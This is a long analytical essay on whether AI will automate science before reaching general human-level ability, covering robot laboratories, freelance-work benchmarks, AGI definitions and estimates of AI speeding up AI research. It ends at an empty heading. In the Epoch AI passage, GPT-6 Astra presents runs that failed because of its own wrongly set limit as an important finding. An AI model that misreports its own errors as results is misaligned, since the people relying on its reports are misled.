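Mathematics shows that AI can become superhuman at a central part of a science while remaining mediocre at much else. That same October, agents inside OpenAI still failed at, or needed help with, most of the longer tasks researchers gave them, and the best models still failed at a lot of ordinary paid work. Williams suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model that has it could still struggle to plan a wedding. This uneven progress is strong evidence that solving research problems doesn't require every other human skill. It is weaker evidence that AI will automate *all* of mathematics before reaching general human level, because AI could still be late to learn how to choose questions and build theories.

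AI research also has automatic scores, but they are much easier to fool than a proof checker, as the lucky reruns in Epoch AI's test of invention showed. A sound proof checker rejects a false proof no matter how many times it is submitted. Better mathematics may help AI research indirectly, for instance by leading to faster algorithms, but Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results.

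Other sciences can use proof checking only for the parts they can state exactly. Lean can check that a physicist's conclusion follows from a set of equations, but not that the equations describe nature. In biology even the claims are often vague, because a drug that works in one group of patients may fail in another, and the only way to find out is to test it.

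## Robot laboratories and practical skill

In most sciences, people have to carry out experiments by hand. Biologists pipette liquids, grow cells and load samples into instruments, while chemists grind powders and watch for changes of colour. The argument that science will be automated before general human-level AI depends on research needing few manual skills, which is true of mathematics but not of laboratory work. If machines take as long to learn bench work as household repairs, AI won't automate laboratory science much before everything else. For about two decades, engineers have been building robots that run experiments, and the results show which kinds of bench work are easy to automate.

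### Which steps need hands

King, Peter and Courtney, in an essay for the OECD about robot scientists, describe experimental science as a loop. The table gives its steps, using a test of a yeast gene as the example:

| Step | Example | Does it need hands? |
|---|---|---|
| Form a hypothesis | This gene is responsible for that enzyme | No |
| Write a protocol | Choose the yeast strains, nutrients and timing | No, though it helps to know what the equipment can do |
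| Carry it out | Mix the liquids and incubate them | Yes |
| Measure | Record how fast the yeast grows | Mostly for loading the instrument |
| Revise | Change the probability of the hypothesis and pick the next test | No |

Only the middle of the loop is physical, and much of that is repetitive. Large drug companies already use robots to handle liquids, and machines do most clinical analysis, such as blood tests. But somebody also has to mix stock solutions, replace used plates, clear jams and repair instruments. In most laboratories, people still do much of this work, and robot grippers are clumsy with the many shapes of tube that scientists use.

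Ross King's team built Adam, which they call the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. Yeast has some enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) whose genes nobody had identified. Adam proposed which genes might encode them, chose strains and nutrients to test its hypotheses, measured how the yeast grew and updated the hypotheses. It started more than 100 experiments a day and took a reading from each every 20 minutes. Technicians only had to add supplies and remove waste.

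Adam needed so little help because its designers had narrowed its science. All its hypotheses were about which gene encodes which enzyme, and all its tests measured growth. OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* has a scale from zero to five, like the one for self-driving cars, and only robot scientists reach level four, where people supply little except consumables. Yet people usually give even the most automated systems their hypotheses. The same essay suggests that AI might do Nobel-level science without being fully general, just as computers beat the world chess champion without being able to do anything else. Unlike most research, Adam's work on genes and growth rates was narrow enough to be somewhat like chess.

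### From a mobile robot to Coscientist

In 2020 Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool built a mobile laboratory robot that travelled between eight stations for tasks such as weighing powders, dispensing liquids and measuring gases. It searched for mixtures of chemicals that produce hydrogen from water when light shines on them. It ran 688 experiments, according to *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis and Prospect of Its Application*. The search varied ten things at once and took eight days.

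However, *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis through high-throughput tools* says the system took two years to develop. The group also had to adapt the laboratory to the robot. Counting only the eight days makes the work look far more automated than it was, and a new kind of experiment could have required much more engineering.

A language model could make a laboratory easier to redirect, because people can tell it what they want in ordinary words. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, connected GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and a liquid-handling robot, and called the result Coscientist. They asked it to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon-based molecules. Coscientist looked up the chemistry, chose from the ingredients available, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the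 robot. The program contained a wrong command, which Coscientist corrected after consulting the manual. Both reactions then produced the intended molecules. People made no decisions during these experiments, but they carried the plates between machines.

Two smaller tests went less smoothly. In one, Coscientist had a remote laboratory analyse a caffeine sample, and the equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample. In the other, Coscientist had to identify which wells on a plate contained red, yellow and blue liquid, and it needed a hint to think about how colours absorb light.

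### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

Powders are harder for robots than liquids, because they differ in density, hardness and how they flow. The A-Lab in Berkeley was built to handle them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gave it a list of target materials that calculations had predicted to be stable. It worked on each target as follows:

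1. Software trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature.
2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and ground up the product.
3. An X-ray instrument measured the product, and more software worked out what it contained.
4. If less than half of the product was the target material, a learning algorithm proposed another recipe.

The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days and, by the corrected count, made 36 of 57 materials. It definitely failed to make 17, 11 of them because of slow reactions. When the team reground some of the products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more of the materials. Regrinding is a standard procedure, but the A-Lab's algorithm couldn't choose it.

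The A-Lab team originally reported 41 new compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University reanalysed the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was that the calculations assumed each kind of atom in a crystal had its own regular positions. In disordered crystals, two kinds of atom share the same positions at random. Palgrave said that two thirds of the predicted materials were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. The A-Lab could therefore make a known material and match it to a prediction that looked new. Palgrave also compared the software's X-ray analysis to the work of a complete novice.

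Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, defended the results but agreed that a person could have done a better analysis. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. In January 2026 the team published a correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*, 2026) explaining that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes. They confirmed 36 of these by checking the X-ray patterns by hand, and the other four were inconclusive.

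The dispute came mainly from how the results were interpreted. The robots mixed and heated the powders well enough, so better robots wouldn't have prevented it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, points out that an experiment can confirm that a reaction worked without testing an AI's explanation of why.

### Laboratories in 2026

*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still direct the research and improve the machines. If a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the laboratory stops and alerts a graduate student, who can look through the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

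In a larger project, GPT-5 directed experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to make proteins using the contents of broken-open cells. The reaction mixture has dozens of possible ingredients, whose effects on one another are hard to predict. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots prepared them, incubated them for about 20 hours and measured how much of a glowing test protein they produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

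In six months and six rounds, the system tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals, of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates. The best mixture made a gram of protein for $422, compared with $698 for the previous record:

(698 − 422) / 698 ≈ 40% cheaper

People did much more than load the machines. GPT-5 noted early on that repeated tests of the same mixture gave very different results, so Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed some that were forming solids or were hard to dispense accurately. They bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. They also improved the cell extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. These last changes all came just before a jump in performance, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement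 was due to GPT-5. The $422 figure also comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes. On the robots' plates, the same mixture produced only about a tenth as much protein.

Both the A-Lab and Ginkgo's laboratory could run only procedures that engineers had prepared. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to do some of that engineering. The system builds a simulation of the laboratory, called a "digital twin", from photographs and details of the equipment, and plans the robots' movements in it. It then refines the delicate movements on the real robots, using cameras and force sensors.

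In the main test, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. It wrote a 236-command program for the liquid-handling robot, and a robot arm then moved the plate through sealing and loading in 19 stages. In other tests, a robot opened a spring-locked instrument drawer designed for human hands, and the system designed, printed and installed a missing vial holder. This is a big advance on the Liverpool robot, which took two years to develop, although Astra had existing robots and instruments to work with.

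People still mixed the stock solutions, supplied the initial information and approved the plan. They also had to step in when the AI agents kept disagreeing with one another. Bai and colleagues used only simulation to test the most ambitious scenario, in which a robot takes samples to another floor by lift. The robots in *LabEvolver* (2026) also learn from physical experience, but they rely on basic skills and safety rules that people designed.

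### What people can't write down

On one of the platforms that Bai and colleagues used, an operator had to help work out how deep a needle should go, because the camera images weren't enough. Experienced laboratory workers know thousands of details like this. Philosophers call practical skill tacit knowledge when the people who have it can't fully write it down. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made the idea famous, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance by steering in slight curves, and for a given angle of lean, the radius of the curve must be four times as large at twice the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning the rule wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

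The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in physics. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. Published descriptions were available, but nobody he studied had built a working laser from written instructions alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with somebody who had already built one, and even that didn't guarantee success. One hidden difficulty, which Collins described later, was that a wire connecting two parts of the laser had to be short. Some builders got this right only because they had copied the layout of a working laser, without knowing that the length mattered.

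Chemists still have trouble working from written instructions. *From computational high-throughput screenings to the lab* describes how hard it is to reproduce another laboratory's recipe for metal–organic frameworks, a kind of porous crystal, partly because laboratories don't keep track of how people handled the materials. In one check of 211 measurements of carbon dioxide uptake in these crystals, 20% were unreliable outliers.

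The need for practical skill looks like a problem for language models, which learn mostly from text. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the models lack tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to get cells to grow. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI systems that answered questions about a subject well weren't reliably competent in the laboratory.

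But knowledge can be tacit for different reasons, which Collins distinguished in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). People could write some of it down but haven't, either because they want to keep it secret or because they don't realise it matters. The length of the laser's wire was knowledge of this kind. Robots have an advantage here because they can record every movement, volume and temperature, including those nobody thought were important.

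Other tacit knowledge is physical, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Machines can learn this through sensors and practice. Bai and colleagues found that precise insertion became possible only after they added force sensing, because the cameras couldn't show when parts were touching. Once the robot had learned a movement, the system saved it as a program it could reuse, whereas every human student has to learn the movement from scratch.

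Collins thought the hardest tacit knowledge for machines to acquire was the kind people gain by belonging to a community, such as a sense of which results will convince other specialists. The A-Lab's software lacked something like this when it failed to consider disorder. This is a serious obstacle, but a robot with perfect dexterity would face it too, so it is a problem of research taste rather than manual skill.

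Noticing unexpected results requires both good sensors and judgement. *A Cobotic, Digitally Controlled Schlenk‐line Unlocks Access to Elusive Lewis‐Base Stabilised Copper* describes a short-lived compound that chemists discovered because they saw a brief red flash when they mixed two solutions. Many automated measurements would have been too slow to catch the flash. A fast camera could have recorded it, but software would still have had to recognise that it was worth investigating. After seeing the flash, the chemists needed automated equipment to isolate the product.

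### Doing science without a dexterous robot

AI may not need to do laboratory work itself if it can tell people what to do. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, suggested three existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz of Stanford University, an expert on the subject, picked two others. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and neither of Peltz's helped. This shows that AI can contribute good ideas to experiments that people carry out, though five drugs are a small sample and the example comes from the company that makes Co-Scientist.

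Whether this counts as automated science depends on what the people do. AI could be doing all of the research if they only load plates and empty bins. But a technician who notices that a solution has gone cloudy, works out why and changes the recipe, as Ginkgo's staff did, is doing part of the research.

An AI could also hire a contract laboratory. Drug companies already outsource much of the work of making molecules, and "cloud laboratories" let customers order experiments through software. The customer then doesn't need practical skill, but human technicians at the laboratory may still do the work.

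Simulation requires no physical handling, and it is good for planning a robot's movements or narrowing down a list of candidate materials. It is much less useful for discovering how nature behaves. As *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) explains, a simulator can return only what follows from its rules, and a replay can return only what has already been recorded. Real experiments can contradict both, as when they showed that one squeezed crystal superconducts only in patches.

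Making laboratories easier for robots to work in is probably the most promising option. King and colleagues estimate that standardizing the size of plates for biological samples has raised productivity between a hundredfold and a thousandfold, and they compare its effect to the shipping container's. A robot that moves identical plates between fixed positions needs far less dexterity than a general-purpose robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. Because scientists can redesign a laboratory around its robots, robots could master most bench work years before they can do household repairs, which involve working with whatever is behind the wall. This supports the view that science will be automated before AI can do every task.

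Some laboratory work is hard to standardise. Drug chemists need to measure out milligrams of thousands of different solids, many of them sticky. Laboratories also need repairs, and fixing a leaking pump takes much the same skill as fixing a kitchen sink. A laboratory could avoid some repairs by replacing whole modules when they break, as long as something else can repair or make the modules.

### Skill and waiting time

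Even perfect robots would have to wait for cells to grow. Like the bottlenecks Karnofsky listed, this wait slows the results but doesn't make a laboratory less automated. So only a lack of skill directly affects whether automated science comes before human-level AI.

Some of the A-Lab's failed reactions might have finished if they had stayed in the furnace for longer than the usual four hours. Others needed regrinding, which the system could not choose to do.

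Waiting can also explain less of a long project than one might expect. Ginkgo's project ran for six months, but if all the plates in each round had incubated at the same time, the incubation would have taken only

6 rounds × 20 hours = 120 hours = 5 days

The other 25 weeks or so must have gone to preparation, analysis, the changes people made between rounds, and waiting for equipment. Better automation could shorten most of that. But a trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years, no matter who designs it.

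A good planner can shorten the wait by needing fewer rounds of experiments. If each round takes three weeks, 12 rounds take 36 weeks, but an AI that learns twice as much from each round needs only six rounds, or 18 weeks. Running more experiments at once also helps, unless each one depends on the result of the last. Robots can work at night and at weekends, whereas King and colleagues note that people use expensive laboratory space for only about a quarter of the week, so the same equipment could do up to four times as much work.

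Good hypotheses also save time. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. They had not yet published their result when Co-Scientist, after two days, ranked the same explanation first among five. Having that suggestion early on could have saved the team years, but they would still have had to test it. Google DeepMind expects testing to become the bottleneck in most sciences as AI makes ideas easier to produce.

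Waiting for experimental results can indirectly affect whether science is automated before or after general human-level AI, because AI needs feedback to develop research taste. A model can learn from thousands of protein mixtures in a few months, but when a model chooses treatments for clinical trials, each result may take years.

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each limit matters in different fields:

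| Field | Practical skill needed | Typical wait for a result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | Only computing time |
| AI research on computers | Very little | Minutes to weeks |
| Biochemistry in standard plates | Little, once the solutions are ready | Hours to a day |
| Materials made from powders | Moderate | Hours to days |
| Drug chemistry | High, because the ingredients vary so much | Days to weeks |
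| Cell and animal biology | High, because living things need care and behave unpredictably | Days to months |
| Clinical medicine | Very high, and much of it involves patients | Months to years |

AI could automate plate-based biochemistry long before animal biology, even if it could plan experiments equally well in both. Clinical medicine needs the broadest range of skills, because somebody has to recruit volunteers, examine them and respond if they become ill. Testing a new operation also takes nearly all the skills needed to perform an old one, so AI can't fully automate that kind of research until it can perform surgery.

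## What the same models do in ordinary work

If AI masters research before it matches people at everything else, it should still be bad at some ordinary jobs at that point. Claude, which wrote a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is a general-purpose model, so researchers can also test it on ordinary jobs. By November 2026, its best version could do about two in five freelance projects to a professional standard, up from one in forty for the best AI a year earlier.

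### Paid freelance projects

Those figures come from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test made mostly of jobs that people had been paid to do. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added projects from elsewhere and dropped the unsuitable ones, which left 240. The jobs include animating a pair of earbuds, furnishing a flat and building a browser game in which falling objects merge. The median job took the professional 11.5 hours.

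Each project consists of a client's brief, any files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. An AI agent gets the brief and files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would have accepted it as at least as good. The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's version is accepted.

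In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of them. The table adds later results from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
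| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the early rise came from giving agents more resources. In 2025 an agent could spend at most $30 on a project, and some agents had only an hour. The Center for AI Safety later gave each agent up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 or $150 and more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second AI to criticise the work before the agent submitted it. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 probably came more from the model itself, since Anthropic reported both scores in the same table.

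A rate of 41.3% doesn't mean AI can do 41.3% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team, which probably makes the test too easy. But they also left out most writing because AI could already do much of it, which makes the test too hard. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that clients now want new combinations of skills, so a fixed set of old projects will gradually become less typical of the market.

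### Why projects fail

Many of the agents' failures in 2025 were crude. Some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%, and some work had several of these faults. The agents did better at editing sound, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

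Later failures are harder to spot. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looks good at first, but the prongs holding the stone are too crude for professional work. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was bare and misshapen.

Mazeika and colleagues think many failures happen because agents can't check their own work, especially when checking means looking at something or playing it. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on projects by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had similar trouble, passing more than twice as many as the human evaluators did. To catch GPT-5.5's fake picture, for instance, an evaluator had to open the 3D file and look at the shapes.

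The two kinds of failure matter differently for whether science will be automated before or after general human-level AI. A mathematician doesn't need to know how jewellers make prongs, so AI could automate mathematics without knowing that either. But a researcher does need to notice when a result is wrong, though in mathematics a program can check the proof.

Long projects were no harder for AI than short ones. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a fast game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A model that can do a week of programming may therefore fail at an hour of something else, even though METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder.

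### Physical and personal work

General models are also getting better at controlling robots, at least simulated ones. On RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test that Anthropic ran itself, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%.

A model that scores well in a simulation may not be able to repair a real sink. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this either, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, as well as jobs such as tutoring and customer service. None of these scores covers nursing, roofing or childcare, which are among the jobs that AI seems most likely to master later than research.

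### Ten human abilities

One can also measure the mental abilities the work requires. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities taken from research on human intelligence tests, each out of 10, so a total of 100 would be AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. The last column is a rough judgement.

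| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Does research need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | In many fields |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Yes, unless notes and retraining can replace it |
| Recalling facts accurately | 4 | 4 | Yes, though looking them up helps |
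| Vision | 0 | 4 | Yes, for graphs and most laboratory work |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Rarely |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 | Not much |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and GPT-5 on only one, storing long-term memories. Continual learning depends on this ability, and many other jobs need continual learning as much as research does, so GPT-5's zero isn't evidence that science will be automated either before or after general human-level AI.

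The scoring also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had the full 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so a model that can settle a famous conjecture would score no higher. An AI could therefore reach 100 without any research taste, in which case AGI would come before automated science. An AI could also automate mathematics while still short of 100 because it loses points for hearing. Touch and movement don't count towards the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains of the human model.

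GPT-5's total of 57 also doesn't show that it scored zero on one of the ten abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) is one response to the ten-ability score, and a reader of Epoch AI's newsletter reports that a score penalising uneven profiles would cut GPT-5's total to about 24. Multiplying the ten scores together would give zero. A stricter method is better suited to the question of whether automated science or general human-level AI comes first, because a milestone that requires every skill can't be reached until the last skill is.

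Newer models presumably score higher, but published results for them are hard to find. The coevolution paper, from November 2026, still relies on the scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' table.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Some people think AGI has already arrived. In early September 2026, 凤凰网's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, described the newly released GPT-6 Astra as a model said to have achieved AGI, without naming a source for the claim or defining the term. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces the model as the most intelligent in the world and reports a score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 test. Noah Smith counts the ARC-AGI tests among those meant to show whether AGI has arrived, so someone who defined AGI by such a test could reasonably say that it has.

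Smith had gone further before Astra came out. *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that AI is superintelligent because it combines roughly human reasoning with a computer's speed and memory. He doesn't think it has to beat people at everything, since humans took over the planet despite having worse short-term memories than chimpanzees. His claim is about power, so AI could meet his standard while failing at many human jobs.

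Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI more clearly as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He excludes physical work and dealing with other people, and admits that this also excludes most jobs. Even so, he calls Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

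On a definition like Mollick's, general AI probably comes first. If Fable 5.2 counted as AGI in November 2026, AGI would have arrived 16 months before March 2028, which was still OpenAI's target for its automated researcher. As with OpenAI's charter, this depends on the word "most", which allows an AI to count as AGI even if it can't choose a research problem.

Someone who saw only the following two facts about the same model would reach the opposite conclusion, that science is well ahead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. Yet Fable 5.2 fails nearly three in five freelance projects, many of which an experienced designer would consider routine.

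But this compares AI's best results in science with its average results in freelance work. One could equally compare the research papers that expert reviewers rejected with Fable 5.2's score of 89.3% on a computer-use test and conclude that ordinary work is ahead.

### What a fair comparison would need

The scores don't share a scale either. GPT-6 Astra got 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index. That doesn't mean AI is nearly five times better at mathematics than at professional work, because each score depends on the test's tasks and pass mark. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another test of professional work with different tasks and a different pass mark, Astra passed 42.6% of the tasks, about double its score on the Remote Labor Index.

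Models can rank differently on the same tasks depending on how their work is scored. On an office-work test in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 66.1% to 61.2% when scored against a checklist of requirements, but narrowly loses, 1785 to 1800, on a rating of the kind used to rank chess players.

All-or-nothing marking makes percentages harder still to interpret. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, the client rejects it if any one is missing, and the AI's chance of meeting each is independent of the others:

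| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the client accepts the project |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

A small improvement in the AI can triple the automation rate. So a low rate might mean that AI is far from doing the job, or that it keeps making one or two mistakes that the next model will avoid.

The human standard differs too, because full marks on the Remote Labor Index would require an architect's skill on one project and an animator's or a composer's on the next. A brilliant mathematician would probably fail nearly all of the projects. Fable 5.2 may already do better on the projects overall than any one person could, while still doing worse than the right specialist on most of them.

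A fair comparison would use research projects and other jobs that somebody needed done. The same model would attempt both kinds of work with similar time and money, and specialists would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. They would apply the same standard to both, such as whether they would accept the work from a colleague. Some of the research projects would also let the AI choose the question, because that may be the hardest part of science.

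In a small-scale test, Epoch AI gave models some of its regular tasks, including planning research and designing graphics, and judged the work by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. They had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two newer models didn't meet the standard either.

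The models made similar mistakes in research and design. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 put far too much into one graph, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. Hong and colleagues found that AI was generally better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that take judgement. Science and ordinary work include both kinds of task. If the pattern holds elsewhere, AI could take over the well-defined parts of many jobs, including research, well before it can do any of those jobs in full.

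## Anthropic in 2026: would automated AI research soon bring general AI?

Even if AI automates science first, general human-level AI might follow only months later. An AI that had taken over AI research could work on the skills it still lacked, such as negotiating or repairing houses, and might acquire them quickly. Some of the best evidence on how quickly this could happen comes from Anthropic, which in 2026 let outside researchers study how much its AI was speeding up the company's research.

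### The feedback loop

In recursive self-improvement, AI makes better AI, which then does the next round of improvement. This loop can begin while people still do much of the work. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement makes the researchers 50% faster. If each one takes 20% more work than the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7. But if each one takes 80% more work, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3, so progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

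The loop could shrink the gap in the earlier example where research taste came early. There, AI automated science in 2030 and mastered household repairs, the last skill, in 2035. Suppose three of those five years were software work, and the other two went on building robots and letting them practise in real houses. If AI did the software work ten times faster, the gap would be

3/10 + 2 = 2.3 years

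Negotiation was forecast to be automated in 2031, a year after science. If automating it needed only better software, that year could shrink to about five weeks. Fast AI research could therefore bring AI that can do every *cognitive* task soon after automated science, but AI that can do every task could still come years later.

### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law applies to AI research too. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

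speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can do only half the work of AI research, making it 100 times faster instead of ten times faster barely speeds up the research overall. To speed it up much more, AI has to do more kinds of work, so a lack of research judgement could long limit how much AI accelerates its own development.

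Under the formula, extra work of one kind can't make up for a shortage of another, which seems too strict given Anthropic's records. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before 2025, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that if coding had once taken half of a researcher's time and everything else were a strict bottleneck, the amount of code could at most have doubled. Researchers must have found uses for the extra code, perhaps by trying more variants of each experiment.

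Kwa therefore used the Cobb-Douglas function, economists' standard model for work in which one input can partly replace another:

increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. AI may write longer code to do the same thing, and a rough correction for that alone brings the increase down to about two. Researchers also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. For instance, people at METR have had AI redo a whole project's statistics for a single sanity check.

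### Computing power for experiments

Even if AI did all the labour, it would still need chips to test its ideas, because nobody can be sure that a new training method works until they train a model with it.

AI can get more research out of the same chips by choosing better experiments, as models did on TasteVal, and by making experiments use less compute. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a piece of training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But there must be some limit to how many chips better code can replace.

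In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. They got opposite answers from two reasonable models. In one, labour could easily replace computing power, so automated researchers could accelerate progress enormously with the chips they already had. The other model took account of how large experiments at the frontier have become, and found that labour could hardly replace computing power at all, in which case automated researchers would soon have to wait for more chips.

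Kwa cites an estimate between these two, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Labour 2.8 times as fast would then make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take labour 3.5 times as fast. Kwa adds that computing power has been tripling every year, which by itself raises the research input about 1.6-fold a year.

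Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the assumption that AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress. Here is a simplified version of the calculation:

1. Models improve because of better methods and because of more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half of the progress, methods must now improve three times as fast, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2.
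2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate takes labour that is 3² = 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour.

Cotra's range after the second step is four to nine times, and her rough figure for the present is ten. By the same arithmetic, labour 100 times as fast would make progress (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times as fast, before allowing for harder ideas, so five years of progress would take 11 months. That would be extraordinary, but limited computing power would have reduced a hundredfold gain in the speed of labour to a less than sixfold gain in the speed of progress.

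Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are bad at judging this. Kwa recalls a METR trial in early 2025 in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) also distinguishes doing tasks faster from producing more value, since people may fill the time they save with tasks that were hardly worth doing. When Anthropic's staff were reporting only a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything.

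### METR's assessment of Anthropic

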